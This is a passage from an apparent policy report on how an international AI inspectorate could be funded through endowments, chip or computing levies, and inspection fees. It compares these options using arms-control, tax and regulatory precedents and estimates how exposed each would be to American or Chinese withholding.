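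The treaty could reasonably forbid gifts from any company under inspection and from its controlling shareholders. A weaker rule could let founders give cash without conditions through a common fund, with each founder limited to perhaps 1 percent of the endowment, which would still allow $100 million each if the endowment reached the full $10 billion. Whether laboratories should pay for their own inspections is a separate question, since a compulsory fee does not depend on anyone's generosity.

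### When markets fall

Endowments usually soften the effect of a market fall on spending by basing the annual draw on an average of the fund's past values. The Crop Trust averages the previous twelve quarters. Suppose the model inspectorate uses this rule with a 4 percent draw, its $10 billion fund loses 30 percent early in a year, and returns after that just cover the draw, so the fund stays at $7 billion. The draw falls from $400 million to $360 million at the next annual calculation, then to $320 million and $280 million in the following two years. With UNU's five-year average, the decline to $280 million would take two years longer.

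The final loss of $120 million is larger than the damage from an American refusal to pay, but it arrives gradually, so the inspectorate has time to ask its members for more money or slow its hiring. A reserve would also help. UNU, for example, expects to keep unallocated savings worth about four months' spending in addition to its endowment.

If an inspectorate draws less from its endowment in good years than the rules allow, it can more easily survive a fall in the endowment's value. In 2025 the Crop Trust's board approved a draw of up to 3.7 percent, and the organization drew 3.31 percent.

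### Where to keep the money

An endowment held in the wrong country could make the inspectorate more dependent on a great power. If all $10 billion were in New York, the United States could cut off all the income by freezing the account, whereas it could cut off only 22 percent by withholding dues. A freeze would at least be an openly hostile act, while a government can withhold dues by doing nothing.

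About two thirds of the Russian reserves that Western governments and their allies froze in 2022 were at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. Russia had spent years moving its reserves out of dollars, partly to protect them from American sanctions. This didn't help much, because the countries that issue euros, pounds and yen joined the freeze, and so did Switzerland, despite its tradition of neutrality. Holding several currencies protects a fund only if the governments that issue them are unlikely to act together.

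An American freeze of Afghan money better shows how much protection legal immunity gives. When the Taliban took power in August 2021, the United States blocked about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank kept at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Families of people killed in the 11 September 2001 attacks tried to claim part of it. In 2023 a federal judge ruled against them, partly because the law protects a foreign central bank from such claims. This immunity stopped private creditors from taking the money, but it did not make the American government release it. By the time of the ruling, the government had moved half of the money to a foundation in Switzerland, outside the central bank's control.

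International organizations have stronger protection on paper. A 1946 convention, which the United States and China have both joined, shields the UN's assets, wherever they are, from interference "whether by executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action". The convention does not automatically cover a new inspectorate outside the UN, so an AI treaty would need the same wording. American law gives other international organizations a narrower immunity, which the president can withdraw by executive order. Even the broader wording would work only if governments obeyed it, since nobody could compel the United States or China to unfreeze an account in time to pay staff.

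Neither country would therefore be a good place to keep much of the capital. Using a bank in Geneva would not be enough, because an American company's shares are normally held in an American securities depository wherever the owner lives, and most dollar payments pass through American banks. An endowment that avoided both would have to do without well over half of the world's stock market by value. The rule against owning AI companies would already exclude some of those shares.

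Splitting the fund among several host countries would limit the damage from any one freeze. If four countries held equal shares of the full $10 billion, each could still block $100 million a year, more than the American dues. Eight countries would reduce this to $50 million each. With a $4.2 billion endowment, four countries would be enough to reduce it to $42 million. The hosts should include countries unlikely to join either an American or a Chinese freeze, perhaps Singapore, Brazil or the United Arab Emirates, though some of these would offer less reliable courts.

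The inspectorate would also have to match the currencies of its investments to those of its bills. UNU's headquarters has lost income in dollar terms because the yen has weakened, even though its Japanese support arrives regularly. An inspectorate in Vienna would need a good part of its money in euros.

### Raising the capital at the founding

The best time to ask for capital is probably when governments sign the treaty. Neither the United States nor China will have received an inspection report it resents by then, and each will want the other's data centers inspected. Once a government has given its capital, it can't withhold it to punish the inspectorate for a later finding. Dues prepaid into escrow offer the same protection, but only until they are spent.

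If governments endowed the inspectorate at its founding, they would commit decades of funding when they knew least about it. It would never have carried out an inspection, and they might badly misjudge its size. If the treaty collapsed after three years, governments would dispute what should happen to several billion dollars. Returning the capital to its donors at once would reward whichever government had brought about the collapse. The treaty could instead require the money to be repaid over 20 years or passed to another body that works on AI safety.

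Instalments would make the request easier to accept, and would still help if a government stopped paying. Suppose the United States agrees to give $2.2 billion in five yearly payments of $440 million and stops after two. The inspectorate would still have $880 million, enough to provide $35 million a year, whereas two years of ordinary dues would leave it with nothing once spent.

A much smaller endowment might be realistic from the start. At treaty bodies' current rates, the salaries of 100 inspectors would total up to $13 million a year, which $325 million would cover indefinitely. If each inspector earned $500,000, which is closer to what AI companies pay, the endowment would have to be $1.25 billion. The American share of the smaller fund would be $71.5 million on the UN scale, less than the United States has already given to the Crop Trust's endowment.

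## Levies on chips and computing power

A levy is a compulsory charge on a product or activity, such as the sale of AI chips. Unlike an endowment, which needs a lot of capital before it pays for anything, a levy brings in money from the first year. The payer owes it whether or not inspectors visit. The "evaluation fee" in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) would instead charge AI companies for the cost of their own evaluations.

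A levy of about 0.11 percent on one chip company's sales would pay for the whole model inspectorate. But most of the AI industry is under American jurisdiction, so if governments collected the levy, the United States could cut off far more of the inspectorate's income than the 22 percent it can withhold as dues.

### Five possible bases

The base of a levy is the quantity that determines the bill.

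| Base | Who pays | Who measures | Who would normally collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chip seller, such as Nvidia | The seller's accountants and auditors | Tax authority in the seller's or buyer's country |
| Chip-making equipment | Equipment maker, such as ASML | The maker's accountants and auditors | Tax authority in the maker's country |
| Data-center electricity | Data-center operator | The electricity company's meters | The electricity company, on the government's behalf |
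| Training runs | AI developer | The developer, with checks by inspectors | A national regulator or the inspectorate |
| Tokens | AI provider | The provider's billing system and its cloud company | Tax authority where the customers are |

Chip sales are probably the easiest to measure, since large chip companies already publish audited revenue. Chipmaking equipment has even fewer sellers, but the same machines also make chips for phones and cars, so buyers with no connection to AI would pay much of the levy.

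Electricity is easy to meter, and Virginia has begun to tax its use by data centers. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) describes the charge as the first of its kind in the United States. Virginia kept its sales-tax exemption for data-center equipment. The main drawback of taxing electricity is that a meter can't distinguish AI from other computing. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the electricity behind a search engine counts as AI use if the search results later help to train a model.

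A levy on training runs would fit the inspectorate's purpose best, because those runs create much of the need for inspection. Policy writers often call it a FLOP tax, after the floating-point operations used to measure computing work, and National Law Review's *Will Businesses be Taxed for Using AI?* explains that the model's developer would pay it. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists metering on the chip itself among the mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade", so for now inspectors would have to start from the developer's own records. A treaty that banned the largest training runs would also remove much of the tax base.

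Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models read and write, and providers usually bill business customers by the token. *Position* (2026) proposes a token tax, charged as a percentage of those bills. The provider's cloud company would confirm the total and report it to the government. Each country would tax the tokens used there, which would spread the revenue more widely than the other tax bases would. But a laboratory that trained a dangerous model without selling any tokens would owe no tax.

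### National taxes and international proposals

Nearly all current proposals for AI taxes would fund national governments. Faivre and Cen give three reasons for such taxes: to discourage harm, to redistribute AI's gains, and to pay for oversight. They note that Congress provided up to $10 million for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the 2026 fiscal year. They think a tax on the sector would fund oversight more steadily than annual appropriations, though they acknowledge that the money might not reach regulators unless the law reserves it for them.

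The US Senate can pass tax bills by a simple majority under a procedure called reconciliation. An AI treaty would need a two-thirds vote, so a levy to fund it might be easier to pass than the treaty.

The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026) are warier of taxing computing power. They treat chips as capital, so a tax on owning them discourages investment. They would rather tax AI services at the point of final use while people remain the main consumers. Taxes on computing power become more important in their model if AI systems come to own most capital and reinvest what they produce. They also say taxing a chip maker's monopoly profits would be efficient, because the company would still make the chips. Their argument concerns taxes large enough to fund governments, but a levy of 0.11 percent would probably have too little effect on investment to detect.

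Some of the American proposals are much larger. In a white paper, Senator Ron Wyden (2026) proposed a low single-digit tax on the gross receipts of American data centers. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) reports that his later draft left the rate open and that Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed 10 percent. Wyden is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee from January 2027. Akin, in *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), doubts that Wyden's full package will pass as drafted but expects parts of it to attract support. An inspectorate could ask for a tiny share of such a tax, if Congress were willing to send any of it abroad.

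In the closest international proposal, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) suggests that large technology platforms donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions to a Global Fund for AI. The fund would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and help poorer countries get computing power, data and training. UN News (2026) reports that Guterres set a $3 billion target in February. None of this money would pay for inspections, and companies could stop contributing at any time because the contributions would be voluntary.

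Laurence Tubiana, a French diplomat who helped negotiate the Paris climate agreement, has raised the idea of an AI levy for climate funds, according to Rinnovabili, an Italian environmental news site. It would be a "solidarity levy", which Climate Policy Initiative's *Solidarity Levies* (2026) describes as a levy that governments collect at home and spend on internationally agreed purposes.

### What rate would fund the inspectorate

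Nvidia's data-center revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to Fortune, or $356 billion a year at that pace. The rate the inspectorate needs is

levy rate = budget ÷ taxed sales

which gives 0.11 percent for a budget of $400 million. A buyer would pay about $34 on a $30,000 processor.

The table gives the rate for other bases, using approximate figures from company accounts, Micron's estimate of the memory market and the International Energy Agency's estimate of electricity use.

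| Base | Yearly amount | Rate that raises $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's data-center sales (mid-2026 pace) | $356 billion | 0.11 percent |
| All of TSMC's sales (2024) | $90 billion | 0.44 percent |
| High-bandwidth memory (2025) | $35 billion | 1.1 percent |
| All of ASML's sales (2024) | $31 billion | 1.3 percent |
| Data-center electricity (2024) | 415 billion kilowatt-hours | 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour |

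The older figures probably overstate the rates an inspectorate would need now, because the AI boom has continued since then.

A token levy could also be tiny. The investor Mark Cuban has proposed an American tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens, Digital Today reports. At 50 cents, the inspectorate would need 800 trillion taxed tokens a year. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, though many of those were in free products.

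Raising enough money is therefore the easy part. Nvidia and its rival AMD have already agreed to pay the American government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China, a rate more than 130 times what the inspectorate would need.

### When governments collect

If governments collect a levy and pass it on, each government can withhold whatever it collects. The choice of what to tax therefore determines how much income the inspectorate would lose if a particular government stopped paying.

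| Source of the $400 million | United States can stop | China can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Dues on the UN scale | $88 million | $80 million |
| Levy on data-center electricity | $180 million | $100 million |
| Levy on computing power, by location | $300 million | $60 million |
| Levy on Nvidia's sales, collected from Nvidia | $400 million | Nothing |

The electricity row uses the IEA's estimate that the United States consumed 45 percent of the world's data-center electricity in 2024 and China 25 percent. The next row uses the shares from Pilz and colleagues, so the levy in that row would leave the inspectorate as dependent on US payments as uncapped dues based on computing power would.

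American tax receipts go to the Treasury, so the inspectorate would still need an appropriation, ideally a permanent one, to get its money.

A willing government can keep part of a levy, as France does. Since 2006 it has charged airline passengers a small tax, and much of the money goes to Unitaid, which expands access to medicines in poorer countries. According to *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026), the tax raised about €370 million in 2023, of which Unitaid received €210 million. The French government could choose how to divide the rest.

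### When companies pay the inspectorate directly

Companies could instead pay the inspectorate without going through a treasury. Congress would have to pass a law ordering American companies to pay, but it wouldn't have to approve the money every year. A similar domestic law requires American telephone companies to pay into the Universal Service Fund, which supports phone and internet service in rural areas, schools and libraries. A nonprofit company administers the fund, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2025.

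Direct payment would keep the inspectorate funded if Congress did nothing, but it would offer less protection from a hostile president. In February 2025 Trump used emergency economic powers to authorize sanctions on International Criminal Court officials. A president might use the same powers to forbid Nvidia from paying, which would leave the inspectorate with no income.

Suppose d is the chance that Washington withholds its dues in a given year, and s is the chance that it blocks a levy that funds the whole budget. On average the inspectorate loses less from the levy only if

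s < 0.22 × d

If d is 50 percent, s has to be below 11 percent. That seems possible, since blocking a levy would be as openly hostile as freezing an endowment. But averages understate the levy's risk, because an inspectorate could survive losing 22 percent of its income by laying off some of its staff, but could not survive for long without any income.

### Four earlier levies

Governments have tried to fund international bodies this way before, in oil, aviation, carbon trading and shipping.

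| Levy | Who pays | Who receives the money first | American position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil pollution funds | Companies that receive oil shipped by sea | The funds | Not a member |
| Unitaid airline levy | Passengers | National governments | Does not take part |
| Adaptation Fund | Developers of carbon-cutting projects | The fund, as carbon credits | Never ratified the underlying treaty |
| Shipping carbon charge | Shipowners | A fund at the International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Led the opposition |

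The oil pollution funds are the closest match for direct payment. Governments created the first one by treaty in 1971, after the tanker Torrey Canyon spilled its cargo off Britain. Any company in a member state that receives more than 150,000 tons of oil in a year has to pay. Måns Jacobsson, a former director, described the system as "a mutual insurance company" that governments set up and oil interests pay for. Governments tell the funds which companies received oil and how much, and the funds bill those companies directly. Governments never hold the money, though they can still do harm by failing to report.

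The funds operate without the United States, which has its own fund, and without any part of China except Hong Kong. They can do this because companies in Japan, India, South Korea and many other countries import a lot of oil. But an AI levy based on computing power would lose about three quarters of its base without the United States.

Franczak and Abrar think oil companies accepted the charge because it came with predictable rules and a cap on shipowners' liability. An AI treaty might offer laboratories something similar, such as one inspection that every member accepts in place of several national ones.

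The airline levy also operates without the United States, but it depends heavily on France. Franczak and Abrar say it raises about $300 million a year, while the UN report on AI financing gives a total of just over $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. Nine other governments charge the levy, but France supplies most of the money on either figure. Revenue also fell when the COVID-19 pandemic stopped most flights. Several attempts to create similar levies for other causes have failed.

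Under the Kyoto Protocol, the UN issued carbon credits to projects that cut emissions in developing countries. The Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries cope with climate change, automatically received 2 percent of these credits to sell, before any government could take them. Chinese projects generated more credits than any other country's, so China's industry contributed a large part of the fund's income without the Chinese government having to approve a payment each year. But the fund's income depended on the price of credits, which fell from about €20 in mid-2008 to less than €1 by the end of 2012. The fund raised only a little over $200 million this way, and it now relies mainly on donations from governments.

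An AI inspectorate could copy the method by issuing a registration number for every advanced chip and charging for the number. If members agreed not to install unregistered chips, a buyer who hadn't paid would have trouble using the chips legally.

The attempt to charge ships for their emissions is a discouraging precedent. In April 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) voted 63 to 16 for a plan to charge large ships for emissions above set limits and put the money in an IMO fund. The United States had walked out of the talks. Before the final vote in October, it threatened supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and extra port fees. Members then voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. The charge would have bypassed national treasuries, but governments still had to adopt it, so the United States could delay it by winning a single vote.

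An AI levy would be most at risk at the same stage. The United States would have more at stake in an AI treaty than in the shipping plan, since it would get inspections of China in return, so it might support the levy. An attempt to impose the levy over American objections would probably fail.

### Nvidia, TSMC, ASML or the memory makers

A few companies make the parts that nearly all advanced AI chips depend on, so the inspectorate would need to collect the levy only from them. But collecting from each company would raise its own legal and political problems.

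Nvidia, an American company, has by far the largest AI chip sales, and the US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The Tax Policy Center argues that the 15 percent charge on Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China is in effect an export tax and appears to be unconstitutional. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbor tax on exports because it was a percentage of the cargo's value, which had little to do with the cost of the harbor service. A percentage levy on exported chips could fail for the same reason.

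There are some ways around the ban on export taxes. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and a chip shipped from there to Malaysia was never exported from an American state. Congress could also tax chips that enter the United States, as the Trump administration did in January 2026 with a 25 percent tariff on some advanced AI chips, including ones on their way to China. The ban doesn't apply to chips that stay in American data centers.

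A levy on Nvidia alone would be unfair as well as risky. American export controls keep its best chips out of China, so Chinese buyers would pay very little, and American companies would pay for most of the inspections of both countries. The levy would also miss the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centers.

A levy on TSMC, which manufactures chips for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and many others, would cover nearly all advanced AI chips, but Taiwan's legal status makes it difficult to arrange. Taiwan isn't a UN member, few governments recognize it as a state, and China would refuse to let it sign an AI treaty as one. Other organizations have found compromises that China tolerates. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory" and to a Pacific fisheries commission as a "fishing entity", and the IAEA inspects its nuclear facilities even though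 it isn't a member. If the AI treaty used similar wording, Taiwan could take part and pass its own law requiring TSMC to pay. But a Chinese blockade or invasion would stop the payments just when the other members most needed to know what was happening in Chinese data centers.

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. A levy on ASML would avoid both the export clause and the Taiwan problem. ASML is also the only company in this group through which Chinese buyers would pay a substantial share, because they bought more than a third of its machines by value in 2024, mostly older types. But it takes years for a new machine to produce a large number of AI chips, so the levy would follow the inspectorate's workload only loosely. The Netherlands is also open to American pressure. In 2019, the United States persuaded it to block sales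 of ASML's best machines to China.

High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in an AI chip, comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. South Korea is perhaps the most promising of these hosts because it already charges the airline levy and belongs to the oil pollution funds. But it relies on its alliance with the United States for security, so it would be unlikely to start a chip levy without US agreement.

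Collecting from all four would be safer than choosing one. If Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the memory makers as a group each provided $100 million, Nvidia's rate would fall to 0.03 percent. An American order to stop paying would directly affect Nvidia and Micron. If Micron makes a fifth of the memory, the inspectorate would lose perhaps $120 million, or 30 percent of its budget. That loss would still exceed American dues, and Washington might persuade the other host governments to do the same.

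China's own chip makers would be the remaining gap. Huawei designs AI chips that a Chinese manufacturer produces, so those chips would not pass through any of these four collection points. The United States would have a legitimate complaint if their makers did not pay too, and only Beijing could make them pay.

### When chip sales fall

A fixed rate would give the inspectorate a very unstable income. A levy of 0.11 percent on Nvidia's data-center sales would have raised $17 million in the year to January 2023, when sales were about $15 billion, and $130 million in the year to January 2025, when they were $115 billion. At the mid-2026 pace of sales, it would raise $400 million a year. If sales then fell by half, the inspectorate would lose $200 million a year, more than it would lose if both the United States and China stopped paying their dues.

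It would be better to fix the total the levy raises and adjust the rate each year. The inspectorate would set the rate by dividing its approved budget by the previous year's total sales, and charge each company that rate on its own sales. The United States funds tobacco regulation in a similar way, a precedent that Faivre and Cen mention. Congress has fixed the total at $712 million a year, and companies pay according to their market share, so the regulator's income doesn't fall when people smoke less.

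A levy's rate can still rise sharply when its base shrinks. The Universal Service Fund charged telephone companies about 6 percent of their long-distance and international revenue in 2000 and more than 35 percent in 2025, because that revenue shrank while the fund's costs grew. By contrast, the rate of a chip levy would rise only to 1.1 percent if Nvidia's sales dropped by 90 percent.

Frequent payments would also help with cash flow. If companies paid at the end of each quarter, the inspectorate would receive and spend $100 million every three months. It would need a reserve of about $100 million to cover the first quarter, but would no longer have to wait until September or October for two very large payments.

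### Evasion

Hardly anyone would smuggle a $30,000 chip or move a data center abroad to avoid a $34 charge. Relocation is a bigger worry with national taxes like Gallego's 10 percent. A column in the Taipei Times (2025) argues that a universal levy would limit the problem, but that the United States and China probably wouldn't join one. Governments may also try to keep the industry at home. In November 2026 Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centers overseas, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). If companies responded by building more in the United States, a levy based on the location of computing power would depend even more on Washington.

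Most of the lost revenue would probably come from gaps in the definition of what is taxed. Cuban's token tax would exempt open-source models and AI that runs on personal devices. A token levy would also miss a government laboratory that uses its own model, because the laboratory doesn't bill anyone. A chipmaker could argue that a new product falls just outside the taxed category, or sell a chip cheaply and charge more for the software.

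Small levies also lose revenue when nobody enforces them. Since the UN's 2018 development reforms, donors have owed a 1 percent charge on certain tightly earmarked contributions to pay for coordinating UN work in each country. Franczak and Abrar report that donors apply the charge inconsistently and that it raises about $60 million a year, less than the UN had projected.

Belfield (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, a non-proliferation regime for advanced chips that would back up an international AI agency. Under such an agreement, suppliers could enforce the levy by refusing to ship to a country whose companies hadn't paid it. This would put strong pressure on a country that imports its chips, but little on the United States, which controls much of the supply, or on China if it learned to make enough of its own.

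The payment records might be nearly as useful to the inspectorate as the money. If sellers had to list their customers and the number of chips each one bought, inspectors could compare the lists with the data centers that governments had declared. National tax authorities often have to keep company returns secret, which is another reason to have companies report directly to the inspectorate. The drawback is that anyone planning a hidden data center would then have a much stronger reason than saving $34 to conceal a purchase.

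### Inspectors who need the industry to grow

If the inspectorate received a fixed percentage of chip sales, its income would rise whenever the industry expanded. If it issued an order that cut sales by 30 percent, it would lose $120 million. Its managers might not consciously hesitate over such an order, but companies and governments would have reason to wonder whether the lost income had influenced the decision. Tobacco taxes create a similar conflict. Faivre and Cen note that California spends some of its tobacco tax on teaching children not to smoke, so the program loses money if smoking declines.

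Fixing the total raised by the levy removes most of this conflict, because the inspectorate gets the same sum whether or not the industry grows. But governments would have to approve any increase, which would let the large contributors freeze the budget as they do at the IAEA. A total that rises with the number of monitored chips would avoid the freeze, but it would again give the inspectorate a small interest in the industry's growth.

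A levy on chip sales is also the wrong choice if the treaty succeeds in slowing the industry. If governments agreed to halt production of advanced chips, sales would fall to zero and the levy would raise nothing, while millions of chips already running would still need inspecting. A yearly charge on every registered chip would continue to bring in money. With 20 million chips on the register, a charge of $20 per chip would raise $400 million a year. As owners scrapped old chips, the charge on the rest would rise, but the inspectorate would have fewer chips to watch.

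## Fees charged to the inspected

Under a fee system, the inspected party pays for its own inspection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, bills reactor operators by the hour for its inspectors' time. Because each fee pays for a specific visit to a data center, the treaty can treat a refusal to pay as a refusal of the inspection. A government would find that much harder to explain to the other members than blocking a general levy on chip sales, which it can call a dispute about tax.

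Inspectors would have to visit a laboratory even if it had not paid its fee. Otherwise, a laboratory with something to hide could keep them out by not paying.

### States that pay for their own disarmament checks

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes states with chemical weapons pay for checks on how they store and destroy them, unless the OPCW's Executive Council decides otherwise (*Article IV*, paragraph 16). IAI, an Italian research institute, notes that paragraph 19 of Article V does the same for factories that made the weapons. The charges cover inspectors' pay, travel and living expenses, and the transport of hazardous materials. Ordinary chemical plants pay nothing for their inspections, which members' dues cover. An AI laboratory is more like those plants than a weapons depot, because it would expect to stay in business.

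Governments were slow to pay from the start. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2002) gives these figures, in millions of 2001 dollars:

| Period | Fees budgeted | Fees billed | Total billed since 1997 | Total collected since 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–1998 | 8.2 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.2 |
| 1999 | 6.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 5.1 | 3.3 | 12.6 | 8.9 |
| 2001 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 15.1 | 12.1 |
| 2002 (bills to February, payments to June) | 2.6 (full year) | 0.4 | 15.5 | 13.5 |

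By the end of 1998 the OPCW had collected less than 4 percent of what it had billed governments for inspections. American officials told GAO that the United States and Russia often took several years to pay because both had trouble finding a budget to pay from and getting appropriations. The OPCW also sent bills late and sometimes with errors, and governments withheld payment until it corrected them. In June 2002 governments still owed more than $2 million, of which the United States owed $1.4 million. An AI treaty should require the inspected party to pay first and dispute the bill afterwards.

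Between 1997 and 2001, the OPCW billed only about 64 percent of the fees it had budgeted for. It had based its estimates on governments' own plans for destroying their weapons, which the State Department thought overstated the work by 30 percent or more. An AI inspectorate could likewise overestimate its fee income if laboratories postponed training runs it had expected to inspect.

In 2001 the OPCW carried out only 200 of its 293 planned inspections. GAO blames weak budgeting generally, including unrealistic assumptions about dues and staff costs. Late payment of fees was probably a small part of the problem by then, because states were finally paying old bills. The OPCW collected about $3.2 million in fees that year, compared with the $3.6 million it had budgeted for.

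Fees also vary much more than dues. The Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021) reports that American fees fell from €3.5 million in fiscal year 2018 to €352,000 in 2019, while American dues stayed between €14 million and €15 million. Congress pays both from the same account, so a fee charged to the US government is no safer than its dues.

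After the United States destroyed the last declared chemical weapons in 2023, fee income fell from €1.7 million to €123,000 in a year, according to the OPCW's *Financial Statements of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025). At the end of 2024, governments owed €7.9 million in dues and €6.3 million in fees, and the OPCW had written down €5.9 million of the fees as unlikely to be paid. Fees made up more than two fifths of the unpaid total, though they had brought in only about 2 percent as much as dues in 2023.

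Nothing in Article IV of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes an unpaid bill count as a refused inspection, and the OPCW kept inspecting American and Russian sites while it waited for payment. The main advantage of a fee over dues has therefore never really been tested in arms control.

### Iraq's oil revenue

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and made it liable for the full cost of the inspections. For five years Iraq rejected the UN's terms for selling oil to pay that cost. Donations from governments and Iraqi assets that other countries had frozen funded the inspectors instead.

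In December 1996 Iraq began exporting oil under the UN's oil-for-food program. Buyers paid into an account that the UN controlled at a French bank in New York. Most of the money bought food, medicine and other civilian goods or compensated victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The weapons inspectors got 0.8 percent. The program sold about $64 billion of oil, so their share would have been around $510 million.

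No Iraqi official had to approve these payments. Iraq could interrupt them only by halting its exports, as it did for a month in 2002, or reduce them by smuggling oil. But the payments didn't guarantee the inspectors access to the country. They left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years while the oil revenue continued to arrive.

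Iraq accepted these terms because it had lost a war and couldn't legally sell oil any other way. Security Council sanctions barred other countries from buying it outside the program, and foreign warships in the Gulf stopped some of the smuggling. The United States and China can each veto such sanctions against themselves, and nobody could police their trade that way. They might agree to a similar account when signing an AI treaty, but nobody could make them keep paying into it.

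### What AI companies could pay

Curl suggests that an AI body could charge companies for audits. He counts about 45 companies with the resources to build their own foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as chatbots. At about $200,000 each, they would pay $9 million a year, which he rounds up to $10 million. That is 2.5 percent of the model inspectorate's budget, and collecting it depends on member states passing laws that require the audits.

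The fee needed to cover a larger share of the budget is

fee per company = share of budget × budget ÷ number of companies

To cover half of the $400 million budget, each company would pay $4.4 million, or 22 times Curl's figure. To cover all of it, each would pay $8.9 million. Curl notes that public companies spend an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law of 2002. A fee of $4.4 million is twice that, but it would buy only about 150 advanced chips at $30,000 each. It would be a negligible expense for the largest laboratories but might lead a small one to stop building models.

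Fees should therefore rise with the amount of inspection a company needs, and computing power is a reasonable measure of that. If fees followed the national shares of computing power that Pilz and colleagues found in 2025, American companies would pay about $150 million of the $200 million and Chinese companies $30 million. If five American laboratories accounted for four fifths of the American total in equal shares, each would pay $24 million, or 6 percent of the inspectorate's budget.

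### Separating the payer from the evaluator

AI companies now usually choose their own outside evaluators and often pay them, so an evaluator who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, published in November 2026, compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

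Under the paper's proposal, a law would make companies pay into a ring-fenced fund. An administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them from the fund. Companies and evaluators would have no role in governing the administrator, and a public body would approve its budget and fees.

Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a plan. A committee would first check their expertise and security, then compare prices only among the bids that passed. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but it couldn't pick a replacement. The administrator, which would never see the findings, would pay evaluators for completing stages of the work, with no bonus for a favorable result or for finding more failures.

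Part of the fund would be a protected reserve for repeating tests, responding to incidents and reviewing disputed findings. Documented evidence would trigger its use, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto the work. A tenth of the model inspectorate's $200 million in fees could pay for 100 repeat audits a year at Curl's price.

The reserve could also pay for challenge inspections, which one government requests because it suspects another of a violation. Charging the accused government would let a rival drive up its expenses with weak accusations, while charging the accuser might discourage a poor country from raising its suspicions. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the Executive Council consider charging the accuser only if the request was abusive.

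The proposal is for private evaluators in the United States, and many of the bodies it needs don't exist yet, according to the paper. An international inspectorate would employ its own inspectors, so companies couldn't choose a lenient one. It would still be sensible to keep the inspectors from knowing who had paid.

The paper also proposes that companies pay in advance, which would help the inspectorate keep operating when dues are late. Suppose companies pay $200 million in January and governments owe another $200 million, divided according to the UN scale. If every member except the United States and China also pays in January, the inspectorate has $316 million, enough to operate until mid-October. American and Chinese payments at the end of September would arrive in time. If dues had to cover the full $400 million, the same delay would leave the inspectorate without cash in late July.

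### The American audit regulator

The closest existing precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It inspects the accounting firms that audit public companies. Most of its money comes from the audited companies, which pay according to their market value, rather than from the firms it inspects. Its 2025 budget was almost exactly $400 million, the same as the model inspectorate's.

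The PCAOB enforces its fees by forbidding accounting firms to give a clean audit opinion to a company whose fee is overdue. A public company can't easily do without a clean opinion. An AI treaty could similarly forbid cloud companies to host a large training run for a laboratory that hadn't paid.

But thousands of companies share the PCAOB's costs, and even the largest probably pays less than a tenth of the total. An AI inspectorate would depend on far fewer companies. The fees also haven't made the PCAOB politically safe. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget every year, and in May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it. The Senate dropped that provision after a procedural ruling.

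Companies can influence a regulator even when they pay their fees. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their products, a system that the evaluation paper offers as a precedent. In return, the FDA agreed to target dates for its decisions. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before their deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA disputed some of their data. AI laboratories would probably want deadlines too, and inspectors might then approve a training run before they had finished checking it.

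### When a government forbids payment

If fees cover much of the budget, the inspectorate depends even more on the United States. The figures in the table apply if companies pay in proportion to the computing power in each country and dues on the UN scale cover the rest.

| Income from fees | United States can stop | China can stop | Both can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $88 million | $80 million | $168 million |
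| $9 million | $93 million | $80 million | $172 million |
| $200 million | $194 million | $70 million | $264 million |
| $400 million | $300 million | $60 million | $360 million |

If fees supplied half the budget, the US government could stop almost half of the inspectorate's income by withholding its dues and forbidding American companies to pay their fees. Even if everyone else paid in January, the money would run out in early July.

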